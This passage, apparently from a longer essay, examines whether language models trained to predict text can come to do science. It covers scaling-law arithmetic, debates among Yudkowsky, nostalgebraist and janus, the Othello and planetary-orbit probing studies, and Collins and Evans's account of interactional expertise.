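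Gwern's comparison with people is less secure. People are poor at guessing the next token, probably worse than any GPT model, because they don't know how often every name and phrase occurs. A model could predict better than people on average by knowing more of these frequencies, while reasoning much worse. He set a stricter condition, that the model predict every string as well as a person would, including the dinner-party scheming. A model that met this condition would be hard to dismiss, but nobody can tell from a model's average performance whether it meets it.

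### Predicting more than the writers knew

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human text can be cleverer than the humans who wrote it. His simplest example was a list in which each line gives a product of two prime numbers and then the primes. To write "3,233, 61, 53", someone only has to multiply 61 by 53. A model given 3,233 must find its factors to predict the rest of the line, which becomes extremely hard for large numbers. If the line began with the primes, the model would only have to multiply them to predict the product.

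The same difference occurs in ordinary text. A scientist writes the results section of a paper after seeing the results, while a model must predict them from the preceding text. When a person makes a mistake, the model has to predict that particular mistake, which takes more understanding than making it. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, using a fixed number of layers of calculation per token.

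Yudkowsky did not think GPT-4 could do all this, and he wrote that GPT models obviously wouldn't factor large numbers. He called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. One commenter objected that the difficulty of a task reveals little about what a particular system will learn from it. Another defended the sentence on a more modest reading, that a system trained on prediction isn't guaranteed to stop at the human level. This commenter added that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, but that many people get this wrong. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he had meant.

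On this reading, the post is consistent with what he said in 2021. He had already agreed that storing more patterns requires abstraction, but doubted that GPT's design would get far enough. Both can be true, because a task can keep rewarding an ability that a network never acquires. The post does rule out one argument for his side, that a text predictor can only ever paraphrase because it learns from human writing.

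But the professor debate is the wrong part of the text to look at. A model can predict a familiar argument about inflation very well from memory, because the argument appears online thousands of times in different words. Memory is little help with a new experimental result, which appears first in one paper. A model could therefore be excellent at the debate and poor at predicting results, roughly the combination Yudkowsky described to Ngo.

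### How much the loss can reveal

In 2022 the DeepMind researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla published a scaling formula with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the loss from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the loss from training on too little text. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, observed in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) that under certain assumptions E is the entropy of natural text, meaning the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have.

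The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its limited size adds 0.08 nats to E and its limited text adds 0.16, for a total loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the loss would be about 1.81.

These constants turned out to be unreliable. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues recovered the data points from the original plots and found that the published curve fitted the data badly. Their own fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

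| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Yudkowsky's example | 300 trillion | 10 trillion | 1.79 | 1.86 |

The bottom row is the enlarged GPT that Yudkowsky doubted would match a human, taking each of his 10 trillion training samples as one token. Training it would take about 300 times as much computing power as the model in the row above, but would lower the loss by only 0.02 or 0.03 nats, because nearly all its remaining loss above the floor comes from having too little text. The formula thus gives some support to his doubt about simply adding layers. All these figures except Chinchilla's extrapolate well beyond the models used to fit the curve, and other researchers raised the floor by 0.13 nats when they refitted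 the data. The new floor is slightly above the 1.81 nats that the old constants give for the enlarged Chinchilla.

We can't tell from any of these numbers what a model can do. Suppose that one training token in 100,000 comes from expert economics, and that understanding the subject would save a model 0.3 nats on each of those tokens. Its average loss would then fall by only 0.000003 nats. The improvement from 1.94 to 1.81 is about 40,000 times larger, so it could happen whether or not the model had come to understand economics.

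The gain is large on the economics text. Saving 0.3 nats per token makes each correct token 35% more probable, and the saving comes to 300 nats over an argument of 1,000 tokens. Chinchilla's training text would contain 14 million such tokens, so training would reward the understanding millions of times. But economics would have to share the network's capacity with everything else people write about, and a developer would have to measure the loss on economics alone to see whether the model had learned the economics, because the average loss would not show it.

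### How long a model could pass for a human

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to estimate how much training a model would need to do a job. Their method, which they called the Direct Approach, converts a model's excess loss into the length of text over which the model could pass for a human writer.

Suppose a judge knows exactly how likely a human and the model each are to write any given token. As the judge reads a human's text, each token gives evidence of who wrote it, measured by the logarithm of the ratio of the human's probability to the model's. If E is the entropy of human text, this evidence averages L − E nats per token. To be ten times as confident in the human as in the model, the judge needs ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. By the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's excess is 0.25 nats per token, so this takes about 9 tokens. For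 the model ten times larger, the excess is 0.12 nats, and it takes about 19.

Real judges use far less of the evidence, so the method includes an estimate of how well people can discriminate. If a trained judge picked up a fiftieth of the evidence, for example, the lengths would be about 470 and 930 tokens. Barnett used the term k-performance for writing that a trained judge can't distinguish from a human's up to length k. Halving the excess doubles k, whatever the judge's skill. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* gives the same rule.

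Longer work therefore takes far more computing power. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes about a hundred times the computing power. With the 2022 constants, this halves the excess and so doubles the length over which the model can pass for a human. Reaching 64 times the length takes six doublings, and therefore about a trillion times the computing power. Estimates based on calculations like this suggest that training a model able to write a scientific paper would take about 10^35 operations, more than a hundred billion times as many as Chinchilla's training took.

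The authors intended such figures as an upper bound. Sempere (2023) explained in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that an AI can program if nobody can tell its software projects from an expert's, but it might also be able to program without passing that test. Barnett made the same point about a superhuman model, which a judge could easily recognise because it was better than any person. The figure of 10^35 operations is therefore not a forecast that science is that far away.

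Low loss doesn't guarantee that a model writes well, however. Suppose a model predicts human text perfectly except that it always gives nonsense 1% of the probability. Its loss is only 0.01 nats above the floor, so the ideal judge would need about 230 tokens of human text to reach ten-to-one confidence. But when the model writes its own text, it has a 63% chance of producing some nonsense within 100 tokens. This fault adds little to the loss because the loss is measured on human text, which rarely contains that kind of nonsense.

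Whether a model's papers show that it can do science depends largely on who judges them. Yudkowsky already believed that reviewers accept papers that achieve nothing, and a model that imitated those papers would get past the same reviewers. If the judge could also run the experiments, a model would have to keep getting the results right to pass with one paper after another. It would then be hard to deny that the model could do science, but judging it this way would take as much work as the science itself.

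### Smoother text or better reasoning

nostalgebraist accepted that a perfect predictor would be generally intelligent. He rejected the claim that a feasible reduction in loss would get models noticeably closer. The abilities people cared about might take a hundred more tenfold increases in scale, or lie in a tiny last fraction of the loss, as expert economics does in the calculation above.

He had read tens of thousands of samples, many of them from a blog bot that he kept moving to larger models. As the bot went from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters, he could hardly notice any single increase in size and couldn't name one thing the bot had newly learned. He thought scale mostly removed noise from abilities that small models already had. He attributed this to the way training measures error. Raising the probability of a correct token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, while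 raising it from 50% to 51% lowers it by only 0.02, so a growing model fixes its worst weaknesses first and improves a little at everything.

Nostalgebraist saw the result in one GPT-3 sample. It began as a faultless encyclopedia entry on a Harry Potter film, but then Dumbledore died and later appeared in the hospital wing, and the text ended as a cheerful film review. He thought a larger model would stay coherent for longer but eventually become just as incoherent. With GPT-4, he predicted, Dumbledore would "die and be reborn a little less often". He expected the output of larger models to sound more and more like the product of abstract reasoning, but he expected little to result from this.

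janus, another pseudonymous researcher, replied that small improvements can matter enormously when a task has many steps. If a model gets each token acceptably right 90% of the time and any error is fatal, it completes 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. At 99% per token the probability is 0.37, and at 99.9% it is 0.90. Each of these improvements might look like a little less noise, but together they turn a hopeless task into one that a machine can do. In experiments with collaborators, janus had found that larger models got dramatically better at mathematics problems when they worked in several steps, while their one-step answers improved more smoothly. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, had made a similar point in a comment on Ngo's document, suggesting that lower error rates per step could have outsized effects in programming and engineering.

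nostalgebraist hadn't thought of this and took it seriously. But he pointed out that ordinary writing also takes many steps, and it improves smoothly. He thought this was because most tokens are easy and an odd choice usually isn't fatal. Compounding matters most while the success rate per step is passing through the range in janus's example. A model that can repair its mistakes also changes the sum. If it catches half the errors in the 99% case, its chance of finishing rises from 37% to 61%.

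janus's calculation applies to tasks whose steps a model can already do most of the time. It is much less useful for science as Yudkowsky pictures it, where a model may nearly always fail at one deep step, and so fail at the whole task however reliable the other steps become. On Ngo's spectrum, that deep step would consist of smaller steps that scaling could improve. The calculation can't settle which of them is right, but it does rebut nostalgebraist's inference that barely noticeable improvements are unimportant.

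They also drew opposite conclusions from the same small experiment. janus asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time with a plain instruction, 50% after ten examples, and 76% when the request looked like documentation for the programming language Python. janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned the general pattern but couldn't always use it. nostalgebraist suspected that it was averaging over programming tutorials it had memorised in compressed form. He compared this to shrinking a famously difficult mathematics book with a file-compression program, which doesn't require understanding the mathematics. On this view, a model could become much more capable but would always seem to reason better than it did.

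This disagreement is easier to test than most in the field. Somebody who knows how to sort should be able to handle much longer lists, or lists of unfamiliar things that have an order, where somebody who has only absorbed tutorials should fail.

nostalgebraist had one more reason for doubt, which came from watching himself think. One part of his mind produced fluent arguments in his own voice, and another part examined them and threw most of them away. GPT-3 seemed to have only the fluent part. Once it had written down a bad argument, it treated it as established and carried on. He doubted that models of this design would soon develop the critic inside themselves.

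### How the forecasts turned out

nostalgebraist's forecast about reasoning has failed. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave the loss of GPT-3.5 as about 0.99 on its own test text and that of GPT-4 as about 0.91, and reported that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The test text differs from Chinchilla's, so nobody should compare these numbers with the ones above. Still, the change from GPT-4 was only 0.15, and a company could afford it. When he published his unfinished draft in November 2021, nostalgebraist had already stopped endorsing all of it.

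The figures come from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers' other methods are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The figures can't prove this, because the models that get results have usually also had reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure, as Kaplan pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov estimated that when the base model's perplexity stayed the same, the ability of reasoning models with published parameters still rose about half as fast as at the open frontier.

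Reinforcement learning also produced something like nostalgebraist's critic. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out an attempt, look for mistakes and start again, so they can replace a bad argument. According to OpenAI, this written reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, so the loss doesn't measure one of the main improvements since GPT-3.

janus's expectation has done better. METR, an organisation that measures how well models complete long tasks, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A model could hardly do that if its errors still accumulated as GPT-3's did, though this result too owes something to training beyond prediction.

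In late 2022, nostalgebraist also forecast in *gpt-4 prediction* that businesses would use GPT-4 for much the same things as GPT-3, and about as much, for at least a year. He thought the main obstacle to wider use was that nobody knew how to use these models. As a test, he said that either his forecast or OpenAI's projection of dramatic revenue growth would come true, but not both. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the projection by a wide margin. This counts against his view of what uses people would find for language models more than against his view of scaling.

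The stall that Yudkowsky thought possible has not appeared in the loss, which OpenAI says fell faster in 2026 than before. OpenAI does not publish its models' designs, so this doesn't show how far GPT-3's own design would have gone. Yudkowsky's expectation that conversation and science would arrive close together is harder to judge. GPT-4 could hold humanlike conversations in 2023 and, as he had forecast, did not start writing correct science papers. But it also could not run a company, so the long wait for science that he would have found weird had not clearly begun.

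## The case that text is the wrong material for learning science

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far one design could get by predicting text, but other critics think the problem is the text itself. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that nobody can learn what words mean from words alone. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that science advances at the pace of new observations, which reading can't supply. Bender and Koller's argument is about a model that receives only words, but Pinker's would also apply to a model with cameras if it had to wait for experiments.

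### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a link between form and something outside language, and describe it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker could intend by it. Understanding, in their account, means working out i from e. A language model is trained on a vast number of expressions without the intentions behind them, so in their view it has nothing from which to learn the link.

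They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what rope or coconuts are, so it can't build the catapult. It replies with something B often said to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful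 to say. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus story combines two kinds of failure. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and neither could any other system that had only received words. But it may have failed to give advice about bears because it had read only two people's messages. The internet contains a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons, which a model might be able to put together. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus can only memorise, and GPT-3's addition had already shown that a model can do more.

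Their programming example is clearer. Bender and Koller say that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, couldn't run a program, because code doesn't show what happens when a computer runs it. Colleagues pointed out that real code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition looks unnecessary, because ordinary training already rewards a model for working out how the inputs lead to the outputs, which helps it predict the rest of each test. Ordinary writing contains equivalents of unit tests, such as worked sums and reports of what happened when somebody tried something.

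A text-only model's inability to see or point at things matters much less in economics than it does with physical objects such as coconuts. Nobody can point at inflation. Economists define it as the rate at which a price index rises, and statisticians explain in writing how they collect the prices.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could use symbols alone to work out the unseen thing that produced them. They used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. They trained the model only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The lists used 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start.

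After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

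Li and colleagues then trained small programs called probes to tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% when they used the activity of an untrained network. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a complex enough probe might compute the board itself. To check this, they altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, and then let the model continue. If the model was using this board, its predictions should fit the altered position, and they did. Across 1,000 positions, its predictions of the legal moves averaged 0.12 errors per altered position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The method worked even for positions that can't arise in a legal game.

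*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a much simpler probe was enough if it labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This makes it less likely that the probe was working out the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of model on the game in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. When trained on all 20 million games, each model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves at once.

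Yuan and Søgaard consider this a counterexample to Bender and Koller, but it is only a partial one, because the researchers already knew what an Othello board was and could recognise it in the model. The model could not have learned from the move lists that the game uses discs. Still, the experiments refute the idea that a system trained on symbols can learn only which symbols tend to follow which.

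The hidden board is also less reliable than the first results suggested. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during a game to about 7%. They also describe an earlier experiment on a model trained on championship games. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it then produced mostly invalid games. That model had seen far fewer games, about 140,000, and only the kinds of position that good players reach.

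Human writing is more like the championship games than the random ones, since people write about what they have done or what they think is worth discussing. Models do still learn something about the world from it. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites a study showing that Llama-2, a language model from Meta, represents geographic locations and calendar time internally. But if the Othello result also holds for text, a model's picture of the world will be least reliable in unusual situations, which are often the ones scientists care about.

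### LeCun and the four-year-old

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts that language models are useful but thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In talks in 2024 and 2025, he compared the amount of data a language model trains on with the amount a four-year-old has seen. A large model trains on roughly 10^14 bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone.

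LeCun instead proposes a system that learns from video and other sensory data. It would predict an abstract summary of what happens next, rather than every pixel, and use these predictions to plan its actions. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company to build such systems.

LeCun's comparison shows that text is a small part of human experience, but it says much less about what science requires. Most of those bytes are nearly identical views of the same few rooms. Four-year-olds don't do science despite having seen them, while some people who have been blind from birth do. Much of the evidence in genetics, particle physics and economics also reaches scientists as numbers and symbols. His argument is stronger for work with physical objects, such as getting an apparatus to work or making Yudkowsky's handaxe.

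### Orbits without Newton

If text were the whole problem, a model that learned directly from physical measurements should do better. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the positions of simulated planets to find out whether one that predicted orbits well would have learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses is enough to predict where planets will be. Newton explained the ellipses with a law that also covers tides and falling apples. It gives the force between a planet and the sun as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

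The model had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted orbits extremely well. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

They then trained the model briefly on a new task, predicting the strength of the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. In five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law all five times, so the task was possible.

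Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining force values without saying that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The test was small, covering five solar systems and models that their makers have since replaced. Still, all three models could have explained Newton's law to a student, and they mostly failed to use it when nobody told them it applied. Yudkowsky had expected this kind of gap between stating science and doing it.

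Two later studies complicate the orbit result. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way positions were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. The model never learned an accurate map of space, and without distances it could not have worked out an inverse-square law. This gives some support to LeCun's preference for continuous data.

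Liu, Sanborn and colleagues gave their own model continuous coordinates and added noise in training to make it more robust to its own errors. When its input was the last 100 positions, the model learned to represent orbits as Kepler did, as ellipses. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well, at about 0.9. In Newton's mechanics, two successive positions are enough to determine the next one. When they gave the model only the last two positions, the scores reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

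The Kepler-like model made better predictions because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for lower prediction error would therefore lead away from Newton's law here, which counts against the hope that better prediction always brings deeper understanding. The researchers also chose to show two positions because they already knew the law, and somebody trying to discover it wouldn't have known to do that.

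Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original test damaged what it was meant to measure. Vafa and colleagues had retrained the whole model to predict forces. Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment but left the model unchanged and trained only a simple probe. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, the probe's estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the retrained model. The formula they extracted contained a 1/r² term and an unexplained remainder.

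So the model held more information about force than the first study suggested. But a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues could read the force at least that well from a model that was fitting ellipses. The probe also needed the true forces as training data. A physicist who knew what to look for could find traces of Newton's law in the model, but the model didn't use the law on a new problem.

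None of this shows that text is the wrong material, since the orbit model was trained without text and still failed. It more likely failed because it was trained only on orbits, and ellipses were enough to describe them. Newton also had to explain the Moon, the tides and falling bodies, and one law covered them all. A model trained on text about all of these should be more likely to connect them, although the test of commercial models suggests that in 2025 such training was often not enough.

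### Waiting for the world

In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker responded to Aaronson's idea of an AI copy of Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster. He argued that the extra speed would hardly help, because the number of possible theories must grow exponentially with their complexity. If each theory is a string of n binary digits, there are 2^n possible theories, so a machine that searches a thousand times faster can handle theories only about ten digits longer in the same time (2^10 is 1,024). In his view, scientists succeed only by looking in the tiny region where true theories are likely to be. They find that region using what they already know, and this knowledge depends on experiments, whose data accumulate "at a rate set by the world".

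Aaronson replied that he had given his imaginary Einstein the real one's talent for finding shortcuts and then added the speed. This answer addresses the size of the search but not the wait for data, which Aaronson had accepted from the start. His Einstein would propose experiments to human physicists and then wait a very long time, by its own clock, for the results.

Waiting for experiments can take up most of a project's time. If a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six of experiments, thinking a thousand times faster shortens it to just over six years, because the experiments still take as long as before. But better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Twenty yes-or-no experiments that each rule out half the remaining theories are enough to pick one out of a million, while badly chosen experiments might rule out almost none.

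Pinker's argument is therefore about a limit on the speed of science, which applies to people as well as machines. It is no reason to think that a language model couldn't do the thinking. A model that received only text could still suggest an experiment, read the results when somebody typed them in and suggest the next one, much as a theoretical physicist does.

### Economics and the Lucas critique

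In economics, it is hard to tell from reading alone what caused what, even though governments have published prices, wages and trade figures for generations and economists have written at length about economic crises. If places that raise the minimum wage have lower unemployment, the higher wage may have helped, or those places may have raised it because business was good.

An experiment would settle whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, but governments rarely set wages at random. Economists look for natural experiments, in which events produce a similar comparison by accident. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, and David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants on either side of the border. They found no sign that the increase had reduced employment, and other economists disputed their data. People can argue about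 the case using only what has already been written, but somebody first had to survey the restaurants before and after the change.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out a further problem. People change their behaviour when policy changes, so a pattern from the past may disappear as soon as a government tries to use it. His critique is easiest to see in the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A simple version is

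u = u* − a(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, u* is its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, and a is a positive number. Suppose a is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. If the government lets inflation rise to 5%, unemployment falls 1.5 percentage points below normal. Once people expect 5%, unemployment returns to normal but inflation stays at 5%. A model trained on years when expectations hardly moved would learn that governments can lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But in the 1970s, many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment.

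The Phillips curve was a surface generalisation in Yudkowsky's sense, because it failed once expectations changed. Economists usually respond to Lucas's critique by modelling what people want and believe, hoping that these wants and beliefs change less than the patterns they produce. But the models need strong assumptions, which are often wrong.

In 2026 the economists Alex Imas and Arpit Gupta tried another approach, training a network of the same general type as GPT on data simulated from a standard economic model. It forecast far better than the usual statistical methods. But a simulation can produce as much data as researchers want only about an economy whose rules stay the same, and real data include just one Great Recession and one Covid pandemic.

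This led to the argument that economics should scale up models that reason in language. People form their expectations partly from news and speeches, so a model that reads these might detect a change before it appears in the statistics. In February 2020, decades of low inflation gave no sign that inflation would rise. A model that read the news could have reasoned that a pandemic would lead to lockdowns, that lockdowns would disrupt production while governments spent heavily to support people, and that prices would then rise.

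This is a reasonable answer to part of Lucas's critique, because expectations do leave traces in text. But the Covid example is easy to construct in hindsight. Professional forecasters read the same news in 2020, and hardly any predicted that American inflation would reach 9% two years later. A fair test of whether a model would have done better needs one whose training text ends before the event, so that it hasn't learned from later explanations. Those explanations also differ on how much of the inflation came from government spending and how much from broken supply chains. A model can learn to defend either account without learning which is right.

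### With and without new data

A reader can make a real discovery when the evidence already exists and nobody has put it together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson brought together two groups of medical papers that hardly anyone had connected. One reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, and the other linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to unusually viscous blood. From reading alone, he proposed fish oil as a treatment, but it took a clinical trial to find out whether it helped patients.

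A text-only model could do the same kind of work in economics. It could search old laws for borders where policy changed on only one side, or find two theories that imply different values for figures a statistical office published decades ago. It would have to set aside some of the data to check its findings, or it could repeat the mistake of the NHANES papers.

New data become necessary when the remaining theories all fit the existing data. Two economists might explain every past minimum-wage rise equally well and still disagree about what would happen if a country doubled its minimum wage overnight. A language model could work out where their predictions differ and which restaurants to survey. But to find out who was right, a government would have to double the wage and someone would have to count the jobs afterward.

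## Whether holding a position against an expert shows expertise

Bender and Koller doubted that anyone could learn what words mean from words alone. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans hold nearly the opposite view about people. They think a person can come to understand a practice fully by talking for long enough with its practitioners, and still be unable to carry it out. If they are right, someone could hold a position against an economics professor and understand the whole exchange, yet be unable to advance economics.

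### Fluency and contribution

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call the ability to speak the language of a specialist practice interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work and add to it. Anyone who can do the work can also talk about it, but some people, such as specialist journalists, coaches who never played the sport, and sociologists who study scientists, can only talk about it. Collins says of his own knowledge of physics, "I can talk it, but I can't do it" (*Expert opinions*, Times Higher Education).

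This is more than Yudkowsky granted the man with a good memory, or the person in his conversation with Ngo who practises with an editor for a year and still understands no economics. Collins and Evans think real fluency takes understanding, because specialists rely on much that they never spell out. They consider such fluency good enough for technical judgements, and say that peer review, grant committees and the management of large scientific projects depend on it.

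The idea grew partly out of an argument about AI. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had described a woman called Madeleine, who was almost totally disabled from birth and yet spoke fluently. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used her case against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers couldn't be intelligent without bodies. Collins agreed with Lenat that a person can learn a language without the usual bodily experience, but he still thought computers couldn't be intelligent, because nobody could bring them up in a society.

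Collins and Evans later proposed the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that somebody who has only talked with specialists can in principle do as well as a specialist in any test involving language alone. They didn't really believe this. In 2007 they began testing blind people to find the hypothesis's limit, and were surprised not to find it. They now think the hypothesis needs changing for some conditions that affect early brain development. It is also hard to test, because a researcher has to show that the people who failed had every chance to learn the language, and that those who passed had learned from nothing else.

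If the hypothesis is true, even a perfect performance in a spoken debate can't show that the speaker is able to do the work.

### A sociologist among physicists

Collins and Evans test for this fluency with a version of the Turing test that uses people in place of computers. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes how an expert questions a group that includes one outsider and tries to identify the outsider from the answers.

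Collins took such a test, posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. He was not a physicist, but he had spent more than 30 years studying the people who look for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that he and a real gravitational-wave physicist answered seven questions set by an expert. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven were unsure, and two chose Collins.

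None of the nine judges chose the real physicist. If each had a 30% chance of doing so, all nine would fail only about 4% of the time (0.7^9), so judges probably can't spot the sociologist often. If each had a 15% chance, all nine would fail 23% of the time, so the test can't rule out a smaller difference between the two.

The rules also helped Collins. He and Evans say that the questioner could not ask about mathematics or personal matters, such as who had supervised his PhD. The organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to consider only the substance. Excluding style seems fair, but mathematics is much of what a physicist does, so passing showed that Collins could explain and discuss the physics, not that he could derive any of it.

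Collins later took a more elaborate test of eight technical questions, as did other kinds of physicist and other sociologists. His marks compared well with those of the gravitational-wave physicists and were much better than everyone else's. When he marked the answers himself, his marking resembled the specialists'. According to Times Higher Education, even astrophysicists from the laboratory next door tend to do very badly at this kind of test. Collins could therefore talk like a specialist without doing the science, while scientists in a neighbouring field usually could not. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports the same general pattern in other groups, where judges couldn't tell people who were well immersed in a group's language from full members, but could identify people who weren't well immersed.

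Written answers give nobody a chance to object, as Ngo's professor would, but Collins had also faced an expert's objections. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. Collins maintained that the team did not yet understand noise well enough to build LIGO's planned detectors, which had four-kilometre arms, with confidence. Barish replied that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already brought the noise down to the level required, and that the longer arms would provide the remaining improvement needed.

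Collins admits that this looks like a decisive answer. He asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector that the large machines would need. It had not. He then asked whether some noise could depend on the arrangement of the machine. "Of course," said Barish, but he called this technical noise, which is tedious to remove but not a fundamental obstacle.

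Collins, a sociologist, found the assumption behind an expert's objection and made him concede part of the point. He had taken his general case from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he seems to have thought of the question about power recycling on the spot. Yudkowsky distinguishes points read elsewhere from entirely new ones. Many good replies in a debate probably fall between the two, because the speaker applies a known point to a new objection.

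Collins defended his position well, but later events supported Barish's. LIGO's detectors reached their design sensitivity in 2005, and an improved version detected gravitational waves in 2015. Collins also once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself. This led to another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans describe the attempt as futile. His case shows that someone can argue at an expert level and still fail to work out scientific principles for himself, though one man's career can't prove a general rule.

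### What models do not hear

Collins doubts that language models become fluent in the way he did. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he argued that learning from the internet is no substitute for growing up in a society and then joining a group of experts. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it gave a convincing answer that listed six books. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one apparently did not exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles.

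Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that new scientific knowledge often exists at first only in conversation. Scientists who tried to build an early type of gas laser from circuit diagrams naturally placed its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied how it mounted the capacitor, upside down just above the top electrode. This kept a connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential, but an explanation appeared in the literature only later.

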